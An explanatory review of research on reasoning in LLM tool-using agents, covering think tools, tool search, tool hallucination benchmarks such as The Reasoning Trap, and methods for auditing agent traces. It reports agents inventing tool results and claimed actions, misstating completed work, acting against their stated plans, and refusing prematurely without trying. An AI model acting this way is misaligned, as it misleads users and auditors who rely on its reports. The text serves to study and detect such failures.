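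Without the think tool, the cost per puzzle also fell by 32%, from 25 cents to 17. Over 400 puzzles, using the tool cost an extra $32 and led to 23 more solutions, or about $1.39 for each additional one. The average cost per solved puzzle was 43 cents with the tool and 33 cents without it. Whether the tool is worth the extra money depends on the alternatives. Adding more definers would have been a poor use of the money, because each one after the third added less than a percentage point. This suggests that using more tokens before a program is final can help more than using them on another attempt.

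### Reasoning while searching for tools

ToolSearcher gives a less favourable result on a different kind of task, in which an agent chooses suitable tools from a catalogue of more than 16,000. For example, a user who wants dive sites in Thailand and somewhere to stay nearby needs one tool for diving and another for accommodation. The agent can search the catalogue up to eight times, reading five tool descriptions each time. It then lists the tools it has chosen but doesn't call them.

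Dai and colleagues trained the agent with reinforcement learning, and then trained a variant that writes a reasoning step before each search. They scored the final lists in four ways. Precision is the share of listed tools that are correct, recall is the share of needed tools that made the list, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Match is stricter. It is the share of requests for which the list is exactly right.

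| Model | Reasoning before each search | Precision | Recall | F1 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 0.546 | 0.527 | 0.531 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 0.517 | 0.491 | 0.496 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.534 | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.446 | 0.526 | 0.462 | 0.226 |

With reasoning, the smaller model got more lists exactly right but had a lower F1. This can happen when an agent's results become more uneven. Suppose one agent gets half of each list right on three requests, for an average F1 of 0.5 and no exact matches. Another gets one list completely right and two completely wrong, for an average F1 of 0.33 and one exact match. A developer whose agent needs every tool on the list to finish the job might prefer the second agent, while one who shows the list to a person for approval might prefer the first.

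The gain in exact matches is small, about 11 of the 765 test requests, and the researchers report no margins of error. For the larger model, reasoning lowered both F1 and Match. Recall rose a little but precision dropped sharply, so the agent was adding wrong tools to its lists.

Dai and colleagues observed that the thoughts often paraphrased the request instead of planning. The training did not reward useful thoughts. Thoughts may also add little to what is already clear from the searches. In the Thailand example, the agent without reasoning searched for dive sites, then for accommodation, and found the tools for both. A written plan would have described the same switch that was already visible in its queries.

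The token limit is another possible explanation. During training, the agent had a limit of 5,000 tokens per run, and each search could return up to 768. Eight full results alone would exceed the limit. If the reasoning variant had the same limit, its reasoning left less room for search results, and a higher limit might have produced a better agent.

Reasoning did help both models on one group of requests, those that combine tools from a shared collection, often across categories. F1 rose from 0.284 to 0.327 for the smaller model and from 0.294 to 0.302 for the larger. Both models scored lowest on this group, where one would expect a plan to help most. Without error bars, the larger model's increase in particular is too small to rely on.

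The same paper tested the built-in thinking mode of three general-purpose models, with no additional training. Thinking lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B. Exact matches also fell for all three. The researchers suggest that reasoning may have led the searches away from the functions the user needed. The drop for Qwen3.6-27B is much larger than the others, so it would be worth checking whether the parser mishandled that model's think blocks.

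The tasks could plausibly explain the difference between the ARC puzzles and the tool catalogue. A puzzle requires the model to work out an unstated rule, while a search query can often repeat the user's words. Yao and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that thoughts helped far more in a game of household tasks than in looking up facts. But the two newer studies also used different models, and only one retrained its agent to reason, so the tasks may not be the whole explanation.

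### What makes the text useful

An agent may need better reasoning rather than more of it if its thoughts can just paraphrase the request. Hu and colleagues studied how training examples affect the quality of a model's reasoning. Their model answers questions about images using two tools, Zoom, which enlarges part of the picture, and Code, which runs Python. They fine-tuned it on three sets of 2,000 examples with similar total lengths but different numbers of tool calls. They then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers.

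| Calls per tool-using example | Reasoning tokens before each call | Questions with a tool call, after fine-tuning | Questions with a tool call, after reinforcement learning | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 302 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | 161 | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

The model that had seen the most tool calls almost stopped making them. A simple model of reinforcement learning explains how this can happen. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts, and D the accuracy of attempts without tools. Overall accuracy is A = IC + (1 − I)D. If training raises the probability of attempts that do better than A and lowers the rest in proportion, the share of attempts with tools changes at this rate:

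dI/dt = I(C − A) = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use therefore grows only if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them. If half the attempts use a tool and succeed 40% of the time, while the others succeed 60% of the time, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05, and tool use declines. The equation leaves out much of real training, but it fits the last row of the table. After fine-tuning, the model in that row scored 43.5% with tools available and 63.5% without them, so reinforcement learning would tend to discourage tool calls.

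Hu and colleagues suspected that the calls went wrong because so little reasoning came before them. The three sets can't show this on their own, since examples of similar length with more calls naturally have less room for reasoning before each one. The researchers therefore worked within the third set. They ranked its tool-using examples by the average number of reasoning tokens per call and kept the highest, along with some examples that used no tools. This left 320 examples with a quarter of the original training text. The model went through them four times, so it trained on about as many tokens as before. Several other selections of the same size served as controls:

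| Examples used for fine-tuning | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.24% |
| Most reasoning per call | 69.75% |
| Random | 66.67% |
| Random, but matched for source, tool, number of calls and length | 68.39% |
| Most reasoning in total | 65.15% |

The random selection shows that the improvement didn't come from repeating a small set. The matched selection closed 1.72 points of the 3.08-point gap between random selection and selection by reasoning per call, so more than half of that gap came from the kinds of examples the ranking happened to favour. The remaining 1.36 points are the best estimate of what reasoning per call contributed.

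That estimate is uncertain. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, averaging 67.47% for the full set and 69.58% for the selection by reasoning per call. The selection scored higher in every run, but the full set's scores had a standard deviation of 1.08 points, not much less than the estimate of 1.36. They report no repeated runs for the matched selection.

Selecting examples by total reasoning length did worse than using all of them. By that measure, an example with eight calls and 40 tokens of reasoning before each (320 in total) ranks above one with four calls and 70 tokens before each (280), although it explains each decision less. The selection probably also changed the mix of examples, and it had no matched control, so shorter reasoning before each call may not explain the entire loss.

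In their most direct test, Hu and colleagues shortened the reasoning but left the calls, arguments, results and final answers unchanged. They kept the earliest sentences and the last sentence before each call, up to about half the original length, and deleted the middle. In the weather run, a thought might read "I have Oslo's temperature. The user wants a comparison, so one city isn't enough. Lisbon is next." The shortened version would lose the second sentence, which explains why another look-up is needed.

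Accuracy fell on all five benchmarks, and overall from 67.92% to 65.85%. Both versions used the same markers, so the markers can't explain the drop. Repetition might explain part of it, because the researchers equalised the amount of reasoning by training four times on the shortened examples and twice on the originals. The model trained on the shortened examples therefore saw each call and answer twice as often. Deleting the middle of a paragraph also leaves a gap in the argument. Rewriting each thought to half its length while keeping the reason for the call would show whether the shorter length or the missing reason lowered accuracy.

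It is less clear how much of the improvement came through tool calls. On ChartQA, a set of 2,500 questions about charts, the model trained on the examples with the most reasoning per call scored one percentage point higher with tools available than without them. That is a net gain of 25 correct answers, but the model called a tool on only 0.6% of questions, or about 15. Even if every call corrected a wrong answer, about ten of the extra correct answers must have come from questions where the model didn't call a tool. The prompt with tools has different instructions, which may have affected those answers.

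Hu and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, to judge the calls that did occur after reinforcement learning. They compared the model trained on all the examples with the one trained on the examples that had the most reasoning per call:

| Judgement | Benchmark | All examples | Most reasoning per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first call was justified | MathVista | 62.5% | 46.9% |
| The first call was justified | WeMath | 18.2% | 43.8% |
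| The tool and arguments were suitable | MathVista | 21.5% | 35.5% |
| The tool and arguments were suitable | WeMath | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| The model used the code's output correctly | MathVista | 41.9% | 71.3% |
| The model used the code's output correctly | WeMath | 58.5% | 84.2% |

The second model wrote better calls and made much better use of the results, but it wasn't consistently better at deciding whether to call a tool. The two models chose to use tools on different questions, so one may have faced easier cases. The samples also seem small. Of the eight rates reported for first calls, including those before reinforcement learning, seven are multiples of 1/32 after rounding, which would fit samples of 32 runs.

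### Changing only the tags

None of these four studies changes only the tags while keeping the reasoning the same. The shortened examples come closest to the reverse, keeping the same markers but changing the text inside them. When Wu and colleagues removed their format reward, they also removed the required think block, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

A developer could run the missing test in two ways. The one that takes less compute needs no training. The developer stops recorded runs just before a tool call, gives the model the same reasoning once between think tags and once as ordinary text, and compares how often the next call is correct. A model that learned to reason inside tags might do worse without them only because the text looks unfamiliar. Lower accuracy without the tags would therefore show that the model depends on its training format, but not that tagged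 reasoning is better in general.

The other way is to train two copies of a model on the same traces, with the think tags deleted from one set but the reasoning kept. A²FM and Beacon already leave some reasoning untagged, so an agent can work in this format. The parser would have to accept both versions, and tool calls would keep their tags so the runtime could find them. If both models chose equally good calls over several training runs, the think tags would only help software and readers, and any gain in accuracy would have to come from the reasoning or the training that produced it.

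## When does required reasoning make agents less reliable?

Accuracy benchmarks mostly set tasks that an agent's tools can handle, but users also ask for things the tools can't do. If someone asks the weather agent to book a train, it should say that it can't, but models often call a tool anyway. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant, leading models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, and the rate reached 37.5% among open models. In at least one experiment, training a model to reason before it acts made this error far more common.

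### The Reasoning Trap

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built SimpleToolHalluBench, a benchmark that measures tool hallucination. It covers 296 tools for purposes such as web search, bank transfers and healthcare. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool, and human annotators removed any that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge.

In the no-tool test, the user names a tool that the agent doesn't have, for example by asking it to find a restaurant's address with "get_restaurant_address". In the distractor test, the user describes a task that the agent's only tool can't help with. For example, one user wants a car to take Highway 101, but the tool updates the car's sensor calibration.

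Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the responses. It counts a hallucination if the agent claims that the missing tool exists, uses it, invents a substitute or answers the request anyway. The agent is allowed to explain how the user could call such a tool elsewhere. This measure is broader than a count of tool calls. For example, it counted a hallucination when Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have looked up the restaurant and gave its address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA", even though the runtime had no call to execute.

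In their central experiment, Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require several tools. One version had to write a think block before acting, and the other called tools directly. The data, reward function and training settings were the same for both.

| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
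| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning block | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a reasoning block | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

With no tool available, the model trained to reason hallucinated on 267 of the 296 requests, up from 103 before training. The version trained without reasoning got only slightly worse, so reinforcement learning on these tasks doesn't explain the increase by itself. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with it.

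The unequal rewards complicate this conclusion. The model with reasoning gained 0.23 in task reward and the model without it gained 0.06, so the first may have hallucinated more simply because its training progressed further. If hallucination rose in proportion to reward, at the rate seen in the model without reasoning, a gain of 0.23 would add about 25 points in the no-tool test and 34 in the distractor test. The actual increases were 55 and 45, and the second could not have been larger because the rate reached 100%. On this rough estimate, reasoning did additional harm, but the extra progress in training could account for much of the increase. A fairer comparison would use an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning model, when its reward was about 0.28, like that of the model without reasoning.

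It's also unclear how much of the harm comes from reasoning at the time of the request. The system prompt in the no-tool test is "You are a helpful assistant", with no instruction to think. In a published example from that test, the model trained with reasoning blocks responds without a think block. It writes a line of code for a bank transfer and tells the user that the call will move $500. Training with reasoning blocks may have changed how the model behaves even when it doesn't write one.

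In the distractor test, the judge might find more to fault in a response that includes reasoning. One published response consists only of a think block in which the model suggests that calibrating the sensors "might help in choosing the best route". It is labeled "hallucination", although the example shows no tool call. Yin and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and found that the vast majority agreed with human evaluation, but they give no figure.

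### Why reward and hallucination can rise together

Every SynTool task has a solution that uses the available tools, so a model never earns anything there by declining. Let p be the probability that the model attempts a task and s its success rate when it does. Its average reward is then:

R = ps

Reward rises with p, the share of tasks the model attempts, even if the model gets no better at using tools. If a model attempts 60% of tasks and succeeds in half of its attempts, its reward is 0.30. If it attempts every task with the same success rate, its reward is 0.50. In a test where no tool fits, every attempt is an error, so the same change would raise its error rate from 60% to 100%.

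Adding impossible tasks to the training data changes the incentive. Suppose they make up a share q of the tasks and the model earns 1 for declining them. For a model that can't tell the two kinds apart, the average reward is:

R = (1 − q)ps + q(1 − p)

With s = 0.5, this still favours attempting every task unless more than a third are impossible. A model that can tell possible tasks from impossible ones does better by attempting the former and declining the latter, so the mixture rewards learning the difference.

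The same incentive exists in training without tools. Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and hallucination rose in both of their tool tests. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that this training teaches a model always to answer, because only a correct number earns a reward. He cites AbstentionBench, on which fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average across two pairs of models. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain.

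But the two versions in the central experiment had the same reward function, which gave no reward for declining. That can explain why both got worse, but not why the gap between them was so large. Reasoning may have helped one model learn faster that attempting everything earns more reward. It may also lead a model to justify using an unsuitable tool, as in the thought about calibrating the sensors to choose a route.

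Yin and colleagues ruled out a general loss of ability. After training with reasoning, the model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on multi-turn tool tasks rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who looked only at these benchmarks would think the model had improved.

Their search for a cause inside the network was less conclusive. They compared the model's internal activations before and after training, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the two match. After training on GSM8K, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics questions but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests. This suggested that the training had selectively disrupted how the model handled tools. But in the model trained on SynTool, similarity fell to about 0.87 in the early layers for both kinds of input. That model hallucinated on most requests,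 so selective disruption can't be the whole explanation.

### Switching thinking on and off

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing the weights. Yin and colleagues found more hallucination with thinking on, but *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found fewer calls to irrelevant tools in that mode.

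| Test | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, no tool | Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, no tool | Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Yin and colleagues, distractor | Qwen3-8B | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Yin and colleagues, distractor | Qwen3-32B | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, similar but wrong tool | Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 30.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, similar but wrong tool | Qwen3-14B | 50.8% | 29.2% |

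The first increase in the table is four more responses out of 296 and could easily be chance. The distractor increase for Qwen3-8B is much larger, at about 61 more responses.

Liu and colleagues test models with tools that seem to fit a request but can't fulfill it. In one example, the user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only available tool checks Nintendo Switch prices. The tool takes a game title and a region as arguments, which match the request. With thinking off, the five models in the main experiment called such tools in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, but called randomly chosen tools in less than 0.2%. Thinking may help a model notice that a tool is for the wrong console even when its arguments fit the request.

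The two studies also measure different things. Liu and colleagues count a response as an error if the model's most probable next token opens a tool call, while the judge in *The Reasoning Trap* also counts invented answers. The distractor test also uses different prompts with and without thinking. The prompt for reasoning models includes an instruction to think and then "conduct function calling" if needed. Neither prompt includes instructions for cases where no tool fits.

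Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, ran no-tool and distractor tests on Qwen3 and counted only the calls the model actually wrote. Thinking reduced unnecessary calls but increased how often the model failed to call a tool it needed. The measure and the test requests can affect the results more than the thinking mode does. With thinking off, Ke, Yin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B made a call in 9.1% of no-tool tests and 1.1% of distractor tests, while Yin and colleagues reported 4.1% and 36.2% for the same model.

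Yin and colleagues also compared larger models with separately trained reasoning versions. The rate in the no-tool test rose from 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 1.0% for Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters, to 4.4% for its reasoning version. Larger models have the problem too, but these pairs may differ in more than their reasoning. The controlled training experiment used only one model of 7 billion parameters and one training recipe.

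Newer tests outside tool use also give mixed results:

- *HalluWorld* (2026) found that thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what it could read directly from the context, from 3.7% to 1.7%, but increased errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.
- On questions about videos, *TRAPSBench* (2026) found that thinking made one pair of models better at abstaining and another worse. It attributes the difference to how each model learned to reason.
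- *PhantomBench* (2026) found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, but gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one.

None of these studies repeats the training comparison in *The Reasoning Trap*, but together they suggest that a model's training matters more than the amount of reasoning it writes for a particular request.

### Attempts to reduce tool hallucination

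Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model they had trained with a reasoning block. The first was adding the instruction "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." The second was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better response admitted that a tool was missing, while the worse one invented the tool's output. Others paired a correct call with an unnecessary refusal, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

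| Model | No tool | Distractor | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a reasoning block | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Extra instruction added | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| DPO added | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction barely helped in the no-tool test, where it applied directly. It was poorly suited to the distractor test because the distractor tool is explicitly provided, so a model could obey the instruction and still misuse the tool. DPO helped much more, but the model lost almost half of the reward it had gained in training, and both rates were still higher than before that training.

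Ke and colleagues found a method that reduced hallucination without making agents less useful on the models they tested. Yin and colleagues conclude that this trade-off is unavoidable, but testing two remedies on one model can't establish that. Ke and colleagues trained small detectors to predict from a model's internal activations whether it was about to make an unnecessary call or miss a necessary one. The software adjusted the activations only when a detector predicted a mistake. Across six models with thinking off, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while correct calls on requests that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers did not test it on the model from *The Reasoning Trap*.

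Examples of refusals can reduce or increase wrong tool calls. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on refusals cut calls to similar but wrong tools from 30.4% to 1.4%. Putting one full example of a refusal in the prompt, with its tool definition, raised the rate to 63.7%. They suspect that the additional tool definition strengthened the model's tendency to match arguments to a request.

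The runtime can catch some errors whatever the model does. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking each call against the list of tools that exist. Checking only that the arguments fit a schema isn't enough, because an invented tool has no schema and a permissive validator lets the call through. Checking the list wouldn't stop the call to the sensor calibration tool, which exists, or catch an invented address in the final answer.

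### When thinking replaces a tool call

Reasoning can also lead a model to skip a tool call that it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which one Qwen3-8B model plans the work and sends tasks to other agents, which search the web, run code or read files. Enabling thinking in the planning model raised accuracy on four of five benchmarks. It also reduced the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1, and some of the skipped calls were necessary.

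The researchers describe three such failures, each with one example:

- **Skipped tools.** The model worked through a computational problem in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. Without thinking, it had run code and got the answer right.
- **Corrupted queries.** The model already had a strong belief about part of a question, so it searched for confirmation of that belief. Without thinking, it wrote a neutral query and found the answer in one search.
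- **Premature refusals.** The model decided that an online document was inaccessible and gave a disclaimer without trying to find it.

The weather agent could make any of these mistakes. It might reason that Lisbon is always warmer and skip both look-ups. If it had a web search tool, it might search for "why Lisbon was warmer than Oslo yesterday". Or it might decide that yesterday's figures aren't available yet and give up. In each case, the reasoning could sound sensible and the trace would have all the required tags.

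Thinking also prevented a tool hallucination in the same study. When asked about a line in a video, the system without thinking called a nonexistent video analysis tool 15 times until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it identified the tool as nonexistent and found the line with one web search. Żywot and colleagues don't count how often each kind of case occurred, so these examples don't show which is more common.

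Thinking in the agents that carry out the tasks was less useful. When only those agents could think, accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on two, by one question of 198 and two of 200. Such small falls are weak evidence of harm. The slowdown is clearer, since thinking in these agents added 6.1 seconds per query because each call had its own reasoning. In the planning model, thinking added only 0.6 seconds because it led to fewer calls.

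### Planning and precise movement

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between planning and execution in simulated homes. The agents see a room from a first-person view and choose basic movements, such as rotating by 30 degrees or moving forward half a metre. Separate tests measure whether an agent can describe what it sees, plan a task, turn to centre an object in its view, and get within a metre of an object.

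Peng and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus to think before each action. Thinking improved perception and planning but lowered success at centring objects and reaching them. They suggest that long reasoning adds complexity and interferes with basic actions.

The experiment doesn't test that explanation. The model may also be writing down a wrong angle and then acting on it. If it writes that a lamp is 40 degrees to the right, it will probably turn about 40 degrees, even if the lamp appears to be at 25 in the picture. One could test this by giving the model the correct angle in writing and seeing whether the loss disappears. A developer could require reasoning only when the agent plans or gets stuck, and let it make small corrections without any.

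### Do strict formats reduce reasoning quality?

A format can also restrict the reasoning itself. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with formats such as JSON and XML on models of the time. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter, although JSON sometimes helped with classification.

Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time, so the model answered before it had worked anything out. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that reasoning after the answer brought almost no benefit.

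*Say What You Mean* (Kurt, 2024) disputed the result, arguing that the structured prompts had been worse than the free-text ones. With revised prompts and Llama 3 8B, structured output scored slightly higher than free text on the same reasoning tasks. The differences were small, and the work came from .txt, a company that has an interest in that conclusion because it makes software for structured output. Still, the rerun shows that a poor prompt can make it seem as if the format lowers scores.

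Moghe and Chin's test on visual puzzles also suggests that models can reason effectively in JSON, since the reasoning field in the JSON output nearly doubled DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy. The test had no free-text condition, so JSON may still have led to lower accuracy than free text would have.

Software that enforces a grammar can prevent an agent from writing any reasoning. At each step, it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to a token that starts its reasoning, 0.3 to one that starts a refusal and 0.1 to one that opens a tool call. If the grammar allows only a tool call, the last probability becomes 1. The agent can then neither reason first nor decline, so a request that no tool fits will always produce a bad call. A safer grammar allows free text in the reasoning block, followed by either a tool call or an ordinary reply,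 so the agent can say that it has no suitable tool.

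## What can an auditor check in a tagged trace?

An auditor, either a person or a program, reads a trace to find out what the agent did and whether it should have done it. The table lists five checks on the weather trace, each with a fault it would catch. The checks are ordered from the most mechanical to the one that takes the most judgement.

| Check | Faulty version of the trace | Who can decide |
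|---|---|---|
| Required segments, in order | No tool_response follows the Lisbon call | Code |
| Tool name and arguments against the schema | The call has an argument "town" instead of "city" | Code |
| Call and result against the runtime's own log | The trace has 17°C for Lisbon, but the log has 7°C | Code, with access to the log |
| Claims in the answer against the observations | The answer is "Lisbon, by 23 degrees" | Code for figures, a person or model for most prose |
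| Actions against the plan | The plan lists Oslo and Lisbon, but the agent looks up Oslo and Madrid | Code for a missing or extra call, a person or model for whether the change made sense |

If the model invents a result and puts it between the right tags, four of these checks pass, because a made-up 17°C still leads to a consistent answer. Only the comparison with the log reveals the invention, and only if the runtime wrote the log as it ran the tool. A log extracted from the trace afterwards would contain the same invented result.

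The schema check can also miss errors. It would accept a look-up for "today" because that is a valid value, even though the user asked about yesterday. Code can check the answer's arithmetic by subtracting 4 from 17, but it can't decide whether "Lisbon had much the nicer day" is fair. The auditor also has to compare the answer with text from the runtime, because in a format like Beacon's the model writes the "observation" itself.

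An agent can also follow a bad plan exactly. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores plans separately from their execution. A model judges each plan against a reference, but accepts a different route if it is feasible and respects the task's constraints. On tasks that required a complete plan, GPT-5 wrote a correct one 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 19.5%. GPT-5's most common error was breaking a stated constraint, and an auditor who only compared its actions with its plan would miss that error.

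A trace can pass all five checks and still be false. Suppose the weather tool works out "yesterday" in the wrong time zone and returns figures for the wrong date. The trace matches the log, the subtraction is correct and the plan is complete, but the answer may be wrong. Traces can also be incomplete. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one faulty passage in 1,890 of 2,790 research-agent runs but left some of them out of its benchmark, partly because real logs can have missing records and cut-off tool outputs.

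### Checking claims against their sources

Long runs contain too many claims for a person to look up one by one. Sauron, a verifier that Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe, sorts claims by how software can check them. It expresses each one as a triple:

a = (x, t, ℓ)

Here x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is the place where the evidence should be. Software fetches the content at ℓ, and Sauron rejects the claim if nothing is there. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value of $20,000, code compares it with the content. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so that earlier reasoning about the case can't affect the result.

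In the researchers' running example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. The saved report lists $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. That data appears only in the trace, so someone who read only the reply or the report would have no reason to suspect an error.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal assistant, for which people had labelled 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as its underlying model, Sauron found unmet criteria with an F1 of 0.96. The best alternative, which had access to the final state of the user's data but not the trace, scored 0.92, and a judge given only the agent's response scored 0.65. The gap was wider on the 411 criteria about how the agent had worked, where Sauron scored 0.97 and the best alternative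 scored 0.90.

Access to the trace doesn't explain all of Sauron's advantage. In a second test, the researchers planted faults in other runs and gave two of the rivals the full trace, and Sauron still did better. It caught 97% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 2% of clean runs. Natural faults may be harder to spot than planted ones. Sauron also marks a criterion as unmet when it runs out of budget, so "unmet" can mean that it found no proof either way.

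### Thoughts, actions and results in software repair

Separate segments also let researchers look for patterns across many runs. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled about 14,000 pairs of segments by hand from their 120 software-repair runs, about a quarter of which succeeded. They used open coding, which means they developed the labels as they read. The pairs covered five relationships: a thought and its action, two consecutive thoughts, two consecutive actions, a result and the next thought, and a result and the next action.

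A thought and an action are misaligned if, for example, the agent says it will run the tests for a bug but runs unrelated ones. This was rare, but more common in failed runs:

| Agent | Misaligned pairs in successful runs | Misaligned pairs in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 4.8% |

AutoCodeRover had no misaligned pairs in its ten successful runs, but its runs averaged only six steps, so a single misaligned pair would have raised the rate to nearly 2%.

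Bouzenia and Pradel also report that one of ten successful RepairAgent runs contained a misalignment, compared with 12 of 30 failed ones. Run length could explain much of that gap, since the successful runs averaged 22 steps and the failed ones 40. If every step had an independent 1.4% chance of misalignment, the chance of at least one would be 27% in 22 steps and 43% in 40. Harder bugs could also cause both the misalignments and the failures.

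A single mismatch between what an agent says it will do and what it does can still waste many steps. In one RepairAgent run, the agent had found a plausible fix and said it would refine it, but submitted an empty one. The correct patch was available at step 6, but the run continued to step 38.

Code can easily count some of the patterns, such as repeated actions. RepairAgent repeated its previous action in 11.3% of pairs in failed runs and 5.3% in successful ones. A human or model has to recognise misread results, which were a less useful sign of failure. RepairAgent misread results slightly more often in its successful runs (4.0%) than in its failed ones (3.3%).

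### Scores for efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity

Kim and colleagues turned the same separation into a scoring method, TRACE, which doesn't need a reference solution. It collects each action, its input and its observation in an "evidence bank" and leaves out the thoughts. After n steps with tool calls, the bank is:

E = {(a₁, i₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, iₙ, oₙ)}

A model then makes three kinds of judgement. For efficiency, it picks the smallest set of evidence that supports the final answer, and the score is that set's share of the evidence bank. If the weather agent also looked up Madrid, it would score 2/3. For hallucination, the model checks whether the evidence gathered before each thought supports that thought. For adaptivity, it checks whether the agent tried a sensible alternative after a tool failed.

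TRACE's definition of hallucination is strict because it covers statements based on knowledge the model already had. If the weather agent wrote "Lisbon is usually warmer" before its first look-up, that thought would count as a hallucination even though it's true.

To test the evaluators, Kim and colleagues planted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and recoveries from failed tools in known solutions. GPT-4.1 labelled steps as necessary or unnecessary with 94.2% accuracy when it had the evidence bank and 81.5% when it had the whole trace. The bank raised accuracy on hallucination only from 94.4% to 95.4%, and lowered accuracy on adaptivity from 98.0% to 97.0%.

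They then compared agents on GTA, a set of tasks with tools and images. Three agents had nearly the same answer accuracy:

| Agent | Answer accuracy | Efficiency | Steps without hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% | 0.933 | 0.978 | 0.806 |
| o3-mini | 52.6% | 0.938 | 0.994 | 0.625 |
| Qwen-72B | 52.0% | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.797 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that Qwen-72B is more efficient than GPT-4.1, but their scores differ by only 0.01, while GPT-4.1's score ranged from 0.896 to 0.966 across the four evaluator models. The low adaptivity of o3-mini stands out more, but its four scores all match multiples of 1/22 after rounding, which is consistent with a sample of only 22 tool failures.

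A model can also score well by doing very little. Mistral-7B tended to stop when it couldn't proceed, so it scored 0.999 for avoiding hallucination but answered 1.5% of the questions correctly.

### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run fails, a developer usually wants to know where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. The goal is to find the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition assumes that the later steps adjust correctly after the correction. Read literally, it lets a harmless early slip count as decisive, because the imagined rerun also avoids the later mistakes.

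Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels before discussion. In 2025, the best automatic scores were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find every error in a trace and identify its type. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors. In one trace, the agent writes in its thought that it will call a search agent, but its code only prints the task. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 11% on location and type.

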